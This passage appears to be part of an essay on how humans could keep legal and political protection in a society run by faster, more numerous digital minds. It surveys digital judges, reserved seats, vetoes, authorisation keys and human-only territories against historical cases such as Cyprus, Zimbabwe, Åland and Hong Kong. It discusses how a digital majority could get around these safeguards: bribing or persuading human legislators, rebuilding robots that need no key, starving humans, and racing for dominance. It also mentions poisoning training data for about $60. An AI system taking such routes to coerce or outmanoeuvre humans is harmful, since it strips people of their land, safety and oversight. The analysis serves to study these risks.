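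A government that appointed copies of a single model as judges could therefore decide whole areas of law by its choice of model. For Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, researchers asked five leading models whether someone should break a contract for a better offer if the other side could be fully compensated. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time.

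Somebody might also plant an error on purpose. At a panel described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?*, one speaker cited research suggesting that a person could get a false fact into a model's training data by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains.

Because digital minds can be copied, a society could test a copy of a prospective digital judge on thousands of invented disputes between humans and digital minds before appointing it, which would be impossible with a human candidate. Officials could also correct a mistake in every copy at once. But whoever had the power to do that could change overnight how the whole judiciary ruled, without adding any seats. Life tenure and a protected salary help keep human judges independent. Digital judges would also need protection from anyone who could edit them, pause them or replace them with a more obedient version.

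### Human judges, mixed panels and foreign judges

One remedy would be a right to a human judge. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that even an AI system that accurately predicted a good human judge's decisions would be undesirable, because its predictions would come from correlations in legal texts. This argument is weaker against uploads, who might reason about a case exactly as they did when they were alive.

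A human judge would help only if humans controlled the appointment. Otherwise, a digital government could choose a human who always agreed with it, just as Carrie Buck's institution chose her lawyer. Human judges might also come to depend on digital assistants. According to the University of Chicago Law School, surveys suggest that most US federal judges already use AI tools in some way. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a model of judging in which an AI system helps to write the opinion while a human keeps final control and responsibility. A human judge with a thousand cases waiting might sign such opinions with little review.

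Many humans might voluntarily give up the right to a human judge. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat suggests trying AI judges in minor cases where everyone consents, and says he would have accepted an immediate ruling from one on his own traffic ticket. That is sensible for a traffic ticket, but if human courts became slow enough, people might also accept digital judges in cases about their homes because they could not wait.

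Digital litigants could fairly object that a human judge might favour humans, so mixed panels are easier to defend. Mixed panels seem to work in some places. In Israel's criminal appeals courts, including an Arab judge on the panel reduced the incarceration of Arab defendants by 14–20% and made no such difference to Jewish defendants, according to PoliSciData's *Ethnic Bench Effects*. From the fourteenth century until 1870, English law similarly let foreigners ask for a jury made up half of foreigners. Kings allowed this partly because they wanted foreign merchants to keep coming, a motive that a digital majority might not share.

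A single human on a panel of three could still lose every vote. Requiring unanimity would prevent this, but it would let one stubborn human block any verdict. The majority could also abolish the rule, as Louisiana's convention did in 1898. Without a unanimity rule, the human judge would have to persuade digital colleagues or shame them by dissenting.

Judges could also come from outside the country. The 1995 peace agreement that ended the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina reserves three of the nine seats on the country's constitutional court for foreigners, whom the president of the European Court of Human Rights selects. They cannot be citizens of Bosnia or its neighbours. In 2000, the three foreign judges and two Bosniaks outvoted two Serbs and two Croats to rule that all three peoples had equal status throughout the country. The High Representative, an international official with the power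 to impose laws in Bosnia, then imposed some of the changes this required. When the parliament of the country's Serb-run half voted in 2023 to stop applying the court's decisions, the High Representative annulled the vote.

Hong Kong's foreign judges had no such backing. Since 1997, its highest court has invited judges from countries such as Britain and Australia, normally no more than one on a panel of five. But China's national legislature can override the court by reinterpreting Hong Kong's Basic Law, and first did so in 1999. In 2020, a national security law let the city's leader decide which judges could hear national security cases. Several foreign judges have since left. One of them, Jonathan Sumption, wrote in 2024 that the rule of law was badly compromised in any area the government felt strongly about. The judges' main leverage was the threat to resign, which hurt the government's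 prestige somewhat but did not change its policy.

If digital minds governed every country, any foreign judges would probably be digital too. They might still be fairer than local ones if they had nothing to gain from the humans' land. But they would need either the backing of someone with the High Representative's powers or a government that cared a great deal about its reputation abroad.

### Trials at machine speed

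Even a fair digital court could be useless to humans who cannot keep up with it. If digital minds ran a thousand times faster than humans and the court counted time as they experience it, a 30-day deadline for an appeal would pass in 43 minutes. Judges working at that speed could also produce a thousand years' worth of precedents in a year, so no human lawyer would know what the law was.

Slowing everything down would be unfair to digital litigants, for whom a two-year lawsuit would feel like two thousand years. They would probably move their disputes to private arbitrators. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the American Arbitration Association already has an AI platform, and such systems could decide cases much faster and more cheaply. Public courts might then lose their business and their most powerful supporters.

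A better compromise would be to slow down only the cases in which a human is a party. This has a model in the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives criminal defendants adequate time to prepare and a free interpreter if they cannot understand the language of the court. Humans would need opinions short enough to read and digital lawyers to act as interpreters.

Humans would also need protection while they waited for a hearing, because a fast government could seize a farm and build on it before its owner finished reading the notice. As soon as a debtor files for bankruptcy, US law stops most creditors from collecting. A similar rule could freeze any action against a human until the court had heard the case. If the rule covered every dispute, one human could hold up a power station for what felt to digital minds like centuries. The rule would be easier to defend if it covered only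 harms that no court could undo, such as killing people or cutting off their food.

### Getting officials to obey

Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that courts control neither the sword nor the purse, so they rely on others to enforce their rulings. In 1832, the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia kept two missionaries in prison for months after the Court had overturned their convictions. In 1838, federal soldiers forced most of the Cherokee to leave anyway, and thousands of them died.

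Courts protect rights better when the rest of the government supports them. The Supreme Court declared segregated schools unconstitutional in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), but ten years later only about 1% of Black children in the South attended school with white children. Congress then let federal officials withhold money from segregated schools, and by the early 1970s about 90% did. Levinson observes that most of the Court's major interventions have imposed a national consensus on a few places that resisted it. A digital court could likewise protect humans whom one city mistreated, but only if most digital minds elsewhere disapproved of the mistreatment.

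Lawyers may be the courts' most reliable supporters, because their livelihoods depend on the courts. American lawyers have disagreed about politics but often united to defend judicial power, and digital lawyers might do the same. Popular rulings also build public support, which Levinson compares to a savings account that judges draw on when they make unpopular decisions. A ruling that took almost nothing from the digital majority would use up little of this support, so judges could probably protect a human's life or modest income more safely than a claim to valuable land.

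If digital officials served a human electorate, public support might not be enough, because the police who had to act on a ruling would still be digital. Officials might also rarely need to defy the court openly. If digital judges reacted to the threat of defiance as Hall and Ura think American justices do, they would stop hearing cases in which officials were likely to ignore the ruling.

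## Would chambers, seats and vetoes reserved for humans hold?

A court can usually help humans only after someone has wronged them, and only if officials obey it. Humans might be safer if they helped make the laws and could stop harmful ones from passing. Levinson (2012), in *Rights and Votes*, treats these as alternative ways to protect a minority. A constitution can forbid certain decisions ("rights"), or it can give the minority enough power over decisions to protect itself ("votes"). He uses "votes" broadly, to include seats, vetoes and supermajority rules.

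### Why a minority might prefer votes to rights

Votes would give humans influence over more subjects than rights could cover, but not the definite results that rights are meant to secure. A right to food and land would cover dangers that the drafters foresaw, but nobody could list in advance everything that a society of fast digital minds might do to the climate or the price of electricity. Humans with a share of power could object to each new danger as it arose.

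Many people have also believed that votes last longer than rights. Levinson finds this belief in Madison and in American slaveholders. Southern politicians doubted that a written right to own slaves would restrain a hostile North, so they relied on their seats in Congress. In 1787 both sides expected the South's population to grow faster, but by the late 1850s the North had more than twice as many white people. As the North outgrew it, the South came to depend on an unwritten rule that slave states and free states should have equal numbers of senators. The rule broke down after California joined as a free state in 1850. John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, wanted two presidents, one from each region and each with a veto. Congress never adopted the idea, and civil war followed in 1861. The slaveholders had accepted a share of power that depended on a population forecast, a mistake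 humans would have to avoid.

The political scientist Arend Lijphart developed the modern theory of power-sharing, which he called consociational democracy. Wolff and Cordell list its four features in *Power Sharing*: a coalition government of all the main groups, self-rule in cultural matters, proportional shares of votes and public jobs, and a minority veto. Of the eight classic examples they name, Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and Belgium had long periods of stable democracy, while Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji and Malaysia did not. In the Netherlands, each religious or political bloc needed partners to govern because none had a majority, but a digital majority would not need human partners.

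Levinson notes that no one seems to have explained why votes should outlast rights. He earlier suggested that people tolerate procedures because they expect to win some of the decisions. That would do little to protect a human veto, because digital minds would know in advance that it would be used to block them.

In the early 1990s, South Africa's white government found it harder to obtain a veto than a bill of rights. White South Africans made up about 15% of the population and owned nearly 90% of the land. President F. W. de Klerk's negotiators proposed a presidency that would rotate between white and non-white leaders, and a rule that the main parties must agree on all important decisions. The African National Congress (ANC) accepted a temporary coalition government but refused a permanent veto. De Klerk's party then sought a bill of rights that protected property, which the ANC eventually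 accepted. A digital majority might likewise promise humans safety but refuse to guarantee them power.

### What each design could block

Reserved seats would keep human representation from shrinking as copying increases the number of digital minds, but humans could still lose every vote. Suppose humans have 10 seats out of 100 and two digital parties have 48 and 42. Either party could pass a bill with human help, so both would have a reason to court the human members. If the two parties voted together, they would win 90 to 10. Reserved seats can therefore protect humans from one digital party but not from a united digital majority, unless bills need a supermajority and humans hold enough seats to block one.

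It also matters who elects the members. India reserves seats in its lower house for Dalits, the castes once treated as untouchable, but everyone in the constituency votes. The Dalit leader B. R. Ambedkar accepted this arrangement in 1932 while Gandhi was fasting against separate electorates. He later complained that it produced members who answered to higher-caste voters. If digital minds could vote for the human members, they would choose the humans they found most agreeable.

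A human-only chamber that had to approve every law would be much stronger. It could block taxes, budgets and changes to its own powers. But it could block only the bills it received, so its veto would not help if digital officials stopped delivering food or ignored existing laws.

A narrower veto could cover only listed subjects, such as human land, food supplies, citizenship and the constitution itself. The majority could then govern freely most of the time. But someone would have to decide whether each bill fell within the list, and a digital court might rule that a tax on oxygen was an ordinary tax and not subject to the veto.

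In *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies* (2004), Lijphart recommends proportional representation, a cabinet that the main groups must share, and a federal chamber with less power than the other house.

### Cyprus, 1960–63

Cyprus gave a minority more formal power than almost any other democracy has given one. At independence from Britain in 1960, Turkish Cypriots were roughly 18% of the population. The constitution gave them 15 of the 50 seats in the House of Representatives, compared with 10 if seats had been allocated by population, according to Country Studies' *1960 Constitution*. Taxes, changes to the electoral law and laws on municipalities needed separate majorities of the Greek and Turkish members, so eight of the 15 Turkish members could block a tax. The Turkish Cypriot vice-president could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security.

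Both communities soon used these powers to fight over the settlement. In 1961, Turkish Cypriot members refused to renew the tax laws, partly to make the government give their community the 30% of civil service jobs that the constitution promised. In October 1961, Vice-President Fazıl Küçük vetoed a plan for an army with mixed units because he wanted separate ones. President Makarios, the Greek Cypriot archbishop who led the government, responded by not forming an army, while armed groups in both communities trained in secret.

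In November 1963, Makarios proposed 13 amendments that would have removed the vetoes and the separate majorities. Fighting broke out in December, and Turkish Cypriots left the government. Greek Cypriots have generally called this a walkout and Turkish Cypriots an expulsion. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Constitution*, a partisan account, blames Greek Cypriot hostility to this kind of power-sharing. In 1964, the Supreme Court held that necessity allowed the remaining members to legislate without the Turkish Cypriots.

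The veto had lasted just over three years. Turkish Cypriots had an outside protector in Turkey, which claimed a right to intervene under a 1960 treaty. Turkey invaded in 1974, after Greece's military government backed a coup against Makarios, and the island has been divided since. Turkey's army protected Turkish Cypriots but did not restore their share of power. Their reserved seats still exist in law, and a 1985 constitutional amendment raised the number to 24, but according to Commonwealth Governance's *Constitution of Cyprus*, they have been empty since 1963.

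### Zimbabwe's white seats, 1980–87

Zimbabwe kept a similar promise for the seven years it had agreed to. The settlement that ended white rule reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the House of Assembly for white voters, about 3% of the population. During that time, only a unanimous vote of the House could abolish these seats. After that, 70 votes would be enough.

Robert Mugabe's government controlled the army and could have broken its promise of reserved white seats at any time, but it had reasons to wait. White farmers grew much of the food the country sold, Britain was providing aid, and white-ruled South Africa was next door. The seats were also guaranteed for only seven years and gave their holders little power. White members could not block ordinary laws, and their 20 votes could not stop most constitutional amendments. Parliament abolished the seats in 1987, soon after the guarantee expired.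 Roughly half of the white population had already emigrated. The government began to seize white-owned farms on a large scale in 2000.

Seats in Zimbabwe's parliament protected the Ndebele minority much less than the white minority. In 1980, the party most Ndebele supported won 20 seats in ordinary elections, as many as were reserved for whites. In 1983 and 1984, an army brigade that answered to Mugabe killed thousands of Ndebele civilians. Whites had been safer because the government wanted their farms to keep producing and their foreign friends to stay on good terms with it, and perhaps because they posed less of a political threat. Humans who held seats but produced nothing of value could not count on the same restraint.

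### How the House of Lords lost its veto

Britain's House of Lords gave up its veto without violence. In 1909, its hereditary members, most of them Conservatives, rejected a Liberal government's budget that raised taxes on land and high incomes. The Liberals stayed in office after two elections in 1910, and King George V secretly promised to appoint enough new peers to outvote the opposition if necessary. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, had a draft list of about 250 names. In August 1911, the Lords approved the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114. The act let them delay most bills for about two years and money bills for only a month.

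The threat worked because somebody outside the chamber could add members to it. South Africa's government enlarged its Senate the same way in 1955. A digital majority could do this to a human chamber if it could decide who counted as human or grant human citizenship to people who owed it favours.

The Lords kept one absolute veto, over bills to extend the Commons' own term beyond five years. It has survived for more than a century, probably because it protects voters in general and because governments seldom want to postpone elections. The hereditary peers lost their veto over taxes soon after they used it to protect their own wealth. Humans who wanted a chamber to last might therefore give it some powers that digital minds also valued, such as a veto over postponing elections, although this would not protect human land directly.

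### An army of one's own people

In Fiji, the group with the veto also supplied most of the soldiers, which might seem to make the veto more likely to hold. When Fiji became independent in 1970, people of Indian descent, most of whose ancestors had come to work on sugar plantations, slightly outnumbered indigenous Fijians. The Great Council of Chiefs named 8 of the 22 senators, and laws affecting indigenous land and customs needed the consent of 6 of those 8.

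In 1987, a coalition supported mainly by Indo-Fijians won Fiji's election. Within weeks, Lieutenant Colonel Sitiveni Rabuka overthrew the new government with an army that was almost entirely indigenous. A new constitution in 1990 reserved a majority of seats in the lower house for indigenous Fijians and let their chiefs name 24 of the 34 senators.

The same army later destroyed the chiefs' power. Its commander, Frank Bainimarama, an indigenous Fijian, overthrew the government in December 2006. When the Great Council of Chiefs rejected his choice of vice-president in 2007, he suspended it, and he abolished it in 2012. The 2013 constitution provides for a single chamber with no ethnic seats. A later government, led by Rabuka, revived the council in 2023 but did not restore its senators.

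The chiefs depended on soldiers who were mostly their own people, but those soldiers obeyed their commander. An army of uploads, or even of other humans, could likewise obey its commander rather than the humans who had insisted on it.

### Kosovo

Kosovo's 2008 constitution reserves 20 of the 120 seats in parliament for minorities, half of them for Serbs. An amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of all members and two-thirds of the members in the reserved seats. Laws on listed subjects, such as language, education and local boundaries, need a majority of the whole parliament and a majority of the minority members.

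These rules are still in force. Kosovo's Albanian majority has strong reasons to keep them, because Kosovo's independence depended on Western support and thousands of NATO soldiers remain there. But the majority has found a way around them. Kosovo's leaders wanted to turn a lightly armed security force into an army, and Serb members of parliament would not agree to the constitutional amendment this seemed to require. In 2017, the president proposed to do it by ordinary law, then backed down when NATO and the United States objected. By December 2018, the United States supported the change, and parliament passed ordinary laws that month to begin the conversion while the Serb members stayed away.

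Outside soldiers can therefore keep a veto in place, but the country that sends them also decides which evasions to tolerate.

### What the statistics add

Five cases cannot show how often such arrangements work. Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017), in *Safeguarding Democracy*, tested which kinds of power-sharing rules helped democracies around the world to survive. They combined 19 indicators into three measures and asked whether each one predicted that a country would still be a democracy five years later.

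| Kind of power-sharing | Examples of rules | Clear effect where there was no recent civil war? | Change in the five-year chance of democratic survival after a civil war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Reserved seats, mutual vetoes, compulsory coalitions | No | 8.3% increase |
| Dispersive | Elected regional governments with their own taxes, schools and police | No | 19.7% decrease |
| Constraining | Judicial review, secure tenure for judges, religious freedom | Yes, it helped | 20.9% increase |

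The last column compares a country at the 10th percentile of each scale with one at the 90th. Across all the democracies, an increase of one standard deviation in constraining rules raised the average chance of survival from 95.1% to 97.5%, which roughly halves the risk of failure. In one check, inclusive rules were associated with a lower chance of survival in countries with no current or recent civil war.

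The findings are evidence against the belief that votes are sturdier than rights, because the constraining rules resemble the "rights" side of Levinson's distinction. Inclusive rules helped mainly where groups had recently fought and could fight again. Graham and colleagues explain this by the need to reassure leaders who might otherwise return to war. A digital majority would not need to reassure humans who could not fight, so it would lose the main benefit of giving them seats.

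The study measures whether democracy survived, and it counts a country as democratic if it held free elections in which most adult men could vote. A majority could take the vote from a small minority, and the country would still count as democratic. The measures of power-sharing also rely heavily on written rules. Graham and colleagues list Cyprus from 1975 to 2010 as an example of high inclusive power-sharing, although the Turkish Cypriot seats were empty throughout. The results for countries after civil wars come from only 31 periods of democracy.

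### Deadlock

Calhoun admitted that two groups with vetoes might refuse to compromise when nothing was urgent. But he thought real necessity would force them to agree, just as jurors who must reach a unanimous verdict usually do. Levinson replies that a minority may hold out for unreasonable demands, and that juries sometimes fail too. Some scholars partly blame Yugoslavia's collapse on the mutual vetoes in its 1974 constitution.

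A minority can also use a veto for purposes that have little to do with its safety. In Northern Ireland's Assembly, any 30 of the 108 members could sign a "petition of concern", which required a measure to win substantial support from both unionists and nationalists. In 2015, the Democratic Unionist Party used a petition to block same-sex marriage, although a narrow majority of members had voted for it. In 2020, the parties agreed to tighten the rules.

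Waiting would be especially hard on a fast digital society. If digital minds ran a thousand times faster than humans, a human chamber that took 30 days to consider a bill would keep them waiting for about 82 years of their own experience, even if it approved the bill. The delay would give humans enormous bargaining power and give the majority an equally strong motive to get rid of the chamber. This favours limiting the veto to a short list of subjects that rarely need urgent decisions, such as amendments to the human guarantee, and excluding matters that could not wait a month, such as repairs to a power grid.

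Horowitz (2014) describes an alternative, centripetalism, which uses elections to reward moderate politicians who form coalitions across groups. Nigeria requires a winning presidential candidate to get at least a quarter of the vote in two-thirds of its states. A constitution could require a digital president to win a quarter of human votes. Candidates would then have to offer humans something, and no human could block a bill. But Fiji adopted a voting system with a similar purpose in 1997, and three years later gunmen took its elected government hostage.

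### Refusing what one does not understand

A human chamber could lose its power without anyone abolishing it. Digital legislators would draft bills faster than its members could review them, so the members would have to rely on digital advisers to identify the dangerous ones. If the majority supplied those advisers, the chamber would end up approving whatever the advisers told it to.

Much would depend on whether silence counted as consent or refusal. If a bill passed unless humans objected within 60 days, the majority could overwhelm them with paperwork. If silence counted as refusal, humans could reject anything they did not understand, but they would also block many harmless bills and make deadlock worse. The best compromise might be to count silence as refusal only on the short list of protected subjects, limit how many such bills the majority could submit each year, and pay rival digital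 advisers to find the faults in each one. Human members would still have to judge between experts much cleverer than themselves, as jurors sometimes do now.

Members of a reserved chamber might also sell their consent to its abolition. In January 1799, the Irish House of Commons, which represented few Irish people, narrowly rejected a union with Great Britain that would abolish it. The British government's allies then handed out peerages, pensions and jobs, and promised £15,000 to the owners of each borough that would lose its seats. In 1800, the same house approved the union by a comfortable majority, though some members had honestly changed their minds.

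A digital majority could bribe members of a human chamber to surrender its powers. If it controlled nearly all wealth, making 51 members of a 100-seat chamber rich would cost it almost nothing. It might also offer them longer lives or the chance to be uploaded. Persuasion could be harder to police than bribery, because a digital mind that knew a member's fears and friends in detail might only need to talk to them. Choosing members by lottery for short terms would give the majority less time to work on each one, but would also give members less time to learn. Requiring all humans to confirm any surrender of powers in a referendum would force the majority to bribe more people, but the rule would not help much if humans had come to depend on a digital government for their income.

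### What would a human chamber have to hold?

The power to refuse matters only if the majority cannot go ahead anyway. Charles I of England governed without a parliament for eleven years, then had to call one in 1640 because he needed money for a war against the Scots. Prussia's parliament refused the king's army budget in 1862, but his chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, went on collecting taxes and spending them, and officials and taxpayers obeyed him. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, parliament approved the spending that had already happened.

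Humans would be in the Prussian parliament's position if digital officials ran the tax office and the banks. A budget vote would restrain the majority only if those banks refused to release money without it. If humans owned the chip factories, power stations or computers that digital minds needed, they could threaten to withhold them. But ownership is itself a legal right, and digital engineers and guards could keep a factory running after its human owners had ordered it to stop. Even if humans had physical control, the most they could demand for their consent would be roughly what it would cost the majority to build a replacement, which a prudent majority would start doing early.

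Authorisation keys avoid some of these problems. A key is a secret number that a machine must receive before it will carry out certain instructions. Engineers can split control of it among many people so that any group of at least a chosen size can use it. Suppose 100 humans each hold a share, and 60 shares are enough to approve a change to the software of police robots. If 41 people refused, died or lost their shares, nobody could make the change, however many digital minds wanted it. The majority would have to win over or rob 60 people. Raising the requirement to 90 would make theft harder, but then 11 lost shares would block every repair.

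What the keys locked would matter too. A key that could switch off the digital population would be a standing threat to kill them all, so the majority would have strong reason to remove it. Digital minds would have less to fear from keys required only for a few drastic acts, such as giving police robots new weapons or deleting instructions that protected human life. But the majority could still build new police robots that needed no key, or starve humans without using the police, and anyone able to alter the machines could make them work without the keys.

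## Would territory governed by humans be safer?

Humans with a veto in the capital would still depend on digital officials to collect taxes, police the streets and keep the power on. In a territory of their own, humans could do these jobs themselves. They would win local elections however many digital minds lived elsewhere, and they would have their own revenue and a place to meet, train and store food. If the national government made a decision they strongly opposed, they could carry on as before until someone came to enforce it.

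Territory governed by humans would help them most where they still have votes but digital minds staff the central government. The advantage would disappear if the territory hired digital police and judges because they were cheaper and better at the work.

### A counterweight to the centre

In *Federalism, Liberalism, and the Separation of Loyalties* (2007), the political theorist Jacob Levy defends self-governing provinces as a counterweight to the central government. Provinces can play this role only if they are big enough to resist the centre and their people care enough about them to take their side. Levy points out that real federations tend to have a few large provinces, often with borders that follow old ethnic or historical lines, and constitutions that make the provinces' borders and powers hard to change. This design makes more sense for a counterweight than for two other purposes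 people give for federalism, which are letting citizens move between competing local governments and leaving each decision to the lowest level of government that can handle it.

Critics of entrenchment complain that fixed borders and powers go out of date. But Levy's theory implies that a central government free to improve its provinces could also weaken any province that got in its way. Other critics fear that ethnic provinces encourage secession. On Levy's account, the loyalty that makes secession thinkable also makes the province an effective check on the central government, so a constitution that removed that loyalty would lose much of the check.

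A harder objection is that provinces can oppress their own people, as the southern US states did under segregation. Some outside power must be able to protect individuals from their province. For humans, that power would be digital, and every report of abuse inside the territory would give it a reason to intervene.

Loyalty to a territory also protects it only if its defenders have enough military force. In *The Federalist*, Madison reassured Americans that a federal army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men would face state militias of nearly half a million. In a human territory, the defenders might be the ones outnumbered, by a similar ratio.

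### Åland

The Åland Islands lie between Sweden and Finland, and almost all their inhabitants spoke Swedish when Finland became independent in 1917. They wanted to join Sweden. In 1921, the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, gave the islands to Finland on condition that it protected their language, local customs and self-government. The League's Council agreed to monitor Finland's compliance and hear complaints. Ten countries also agreed to keep the islands free of military bases.

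About 30,000 people live on Åland, roughly 0.5% of Finland's population, and they elect one of the 200 members of Finland's parliament. They could never defend their autonomy with votes there, so they rely on a separate power of consent. Finland cannot amend the Autonomy Act unless two-thirds of Åland's own parliament agrees, in addition to a special majority in Finland's. Åland has its own police, but its courts belong to the Finnish state.

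The islanders also control who can vote for their parliament and who can buy land without a permit. Newcomers normally need Finnish citizenship, five years' residence and adequate Swedish to gain the "right of domicile", which allows both. A human territory would need something much stricter than a waiting period, because one new data centre could house more residents than the rest of the territory. It would also need rules on who counts as human.

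The League dissolved in 1946 and no other body took over supervision of the settlement, but Finland has kept it for eighty years. Finland wants good relations with Sweden, has a Swedish-speaking minority on the mainland too, and would gain little by breaking its word.

### South Tyrol

Italy took South Tyrol from Austria after the First World War, and Mussolini's government tried to stamp out the German language there. In 1946, Italy and Austria agreed that the province's German speakers would have self-government. Italy carried out the agreement through a 1948 autonomy law, but the law made it nearly worthless by joining South Tyrol to neighbouring Trentino in a single region, where Italian speakers had a large majority, and giving most of the powers to the region.

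Austria took the dispute to the United Nations in 1960, and the General Assembly urged Italy and Austria to negotiate. In June 1961, South Tyrolean militants blew up dozens of electricity pylons in one night. The two countries agreed on a package of 137 measures in 1969, and a new autonomy law in 1972 moved most powers from the region to the province. Austria declared the dispute over in 1992, after Italy had carried out the measures.

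South Tyrol now keeps about nine-tenths of the taxes raised there and is one of the richest parts of Italy. Austria kept up the pressure for decades and never had to threaten war, because it had a treaty to cite, a seat at the United Nations and a public that cared about German speakers across the border. The militants probably mattered too, since they made the old arrangement harder for Italy to maintain. A digital majority could easily repeat the border trick of 1948 by merging a human territory with a neighbouring one full of servers.

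### Hong Kong

In 1984, China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its own laws and a high degree of autonomy for fifty years after the 1997 handover. Hong Kong had more of the institutions of a state than Åland or South Tyrol, including its own police, courts, taxes, currency and customs. But a committee friendly to Beijing selected the chief executive, Beijing made the appointment, and China's national legislature could reinterpret or amend Hong Kong's constitution.

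For a time, territory gave people in Hong Kong a place to organise. About half a million marched against a national security bill in 2003, and the local government withdrew it. Even larger protests in 2019 forced the government to withdraw a bill on extradition to the mainland. Beijing then stopped relying on Hong Kong's legislature and imposed its own national security law in June 2020. In 2021, it cut the number of directly elected legislators from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90. Hong Kong's police enforced the new order, and its foreign judges had no power to prevent it.

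Britain declared that China had broken the agreement, but the agreement provided no court to hear the complaint, and nobody expected Britain to go to war. Britain instead created a new visa for people from Hong Kong, and more than 150,000 used it to move there. The United States imposed sanctions and ended Hong Kong's special trading status.

China also had much less to lose by 2020. Hong Kong's economy was about 18% as large as mainland China's in 1997 and just over 2% as large in 2020. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Hong Kong was still a valuable financial centre. Human territory would probably lose its economic importance faster than Hong Kong did.

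### Native American nations

The United States made hundreds of treaties with Native American nations, and many of the treaties reserved land for those nations. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled against Georgia and treated the Cherokee as a distinct political community, but this did not stop their removal.

In an 1867 treaty, the United States promised the Kiowa and their neighbours that nobody could take more of their reservation unless three-quarters of the adult men agreed. Congress later opened the land to settlers under an agreement that, according to the Kiowa leader Lone Wolf, lacked enough valid signatures. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that this made no difference, because Congress had full power over tribal land and could break the treaty, including its three-quarters rule. The Court also held that judges would not question Congress's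 motives.

Tribes lost much of the other land through sales. The Dawes Act of 1887 let the government divide communal reservations into private plots and sell what it called the surplus. Many owners later sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Tribes held about 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934.

The Supreme Court sometimes enforced old promises. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), it ruled five to four that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation, which includes much of Tulsa, so Oklahoma could not prosecute a Native American for a serious crime there. Two years later, after one justice in the majority had died, the Court narrowed the decision's effect in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta*, ruling five to four that states could prosecute non-Natives for crimes against Natives on reservations. *McGirt* did not return any land to the Creek, and Congress could still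 abolish the reservation by saying so clearly.

| Territory | Main rule | Outside guarantor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Åland | Its parliament must consent to changes in its autonomy | The League of Nations until 1946; Sweden informally | Autonomy has lasted since the 1920s and has grown |
| South Tyrol | An international agreement and an autonomy law | Austria | A weak autonomy until 1972, a strong one since |
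| Hong Kong | A treaty promising autonomy until 2047 | Britain, which could protest but not enforce | China took control of its politics in 2020–21 |
| Native American nations | Treaties, some requiring consent to any loss of land | None after the early nineteenth century | Huge losses of land; limited self-government survives |

Territories with a guarantor tended to fare better, but Åland and South Tyrol also belonged to democracies that wanted little from them. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of the guarantor from the effect of a majority with little to gain.

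### A world divided into zones

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes a future Earth with three kinds of zone. Superintelligent AIs own most of the machine zones and fill them with factories and computers. Humans, robots and uploads mingle in the mixed zones. The human-only zones ban machines with human-level intelligence, and life there resembles life today, but with less poverty and disease. These zones began when groups of humans agreed never to sell property in them to non-humans. The only rule the AIs follow is to respect private property, including that of humans.

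Tegmark gives several reasons to doubt that this would last. The AIs might merge, or the smartest might take over. They would need nothing from humans, so it isn't clear why they would respect human property. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has suggested that they would respect humans for having created them, but Tegmark thinks this assumes gratitude, a human emotion that machines may lack. He adds that even humans show little gratitude to the genes that created them, since they use birth control.

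The AIs could also get the land without stealing it. In Tegmark's account, they might persuade people to campaign to end the ban on sales, and even a committed opponent of technology might sell land to save a sick child. The Dawes Act's history makes this a serious worry. A territory would be safer if a trust held the land for all its members and no individual could sell a share, though members could still vote to dissolve the trust.

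Humans might also die out because they have too few children. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to stay steady. If women in a zone of one million people had 1.4 each, every generation would be two-thirds the size of the last. At thirty years a generation, fewer than 1,000 people would remain after about five centuries. But people who chose to live without advanced machines might have larger families than average. The Amish, who restrict their use of modern technology, number more than 400,000 in North America, and their population doubles roughly every twenty years.

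Tegmark compares the human-only zones to Amish communities because neither needs to sell much to its richer neighbours. But American police, courts and armed forces protect the Amish. In 1972, for example, the US Supreme Court sided with Amish parents whom Wisconsin had fined for keeping their teenagers out of school.

People disagree about whether AIs would respect property at all. In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi makes much the same argument as Hanson, that AIs with their own property would not risk undermining the property system by robbing humans. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to a book on the dangers of AI, argues, however, that humans uphold property law among themselves but never extended it to dodos, and often ignored the property of people from other cultures.

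American law weakened Native land rights without threatening settlers' property because it put Native land in a separate category. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that Native nations had a right to occupy their land but could transfer it only to the government. A ban on selling to digital minds would also put a human territory's land in a separate category.

### An Earth kept for humans

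Another proposal would give humans the whole planet while digital minds expanded into space. The physicist J. D. Bernal imagined something similar in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), in which people who have replaced much of their bodies with machinery leave for space and unaltered humans keep the Earth. Bernal thought that if the two groups had to share a planet, the stronger might reduce the numbers of the weaker in self-defence. Separation would avoid this. He suggested that the Earth might even become "a human zoo" whose inhabitants did not know that others were observing and experimenting on them, and he thought this should please both sides.

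The best argument for an Earth reserve is that digital minds would gain little by taking it. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) quotes Bernal's figure that the Earth receives about one two-billionth of the sun's energy. A society that captured just 1% of the sun's output would have 20 million times as much energy as reaches the Earth. If it grew by 10% a year, it would add another Earth's worth about every 17 seconds.

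But Bostrom and Shulman think the same abundance could make coercion more tempting. Nearly all the solar system's resources lie beyond the Earth, so a society with access to them could soon dwarf one without it. They think rivals may prefer to race for overwhelming dominance rather than fight a destructive war early on. The winner could then easily coerce the other side.

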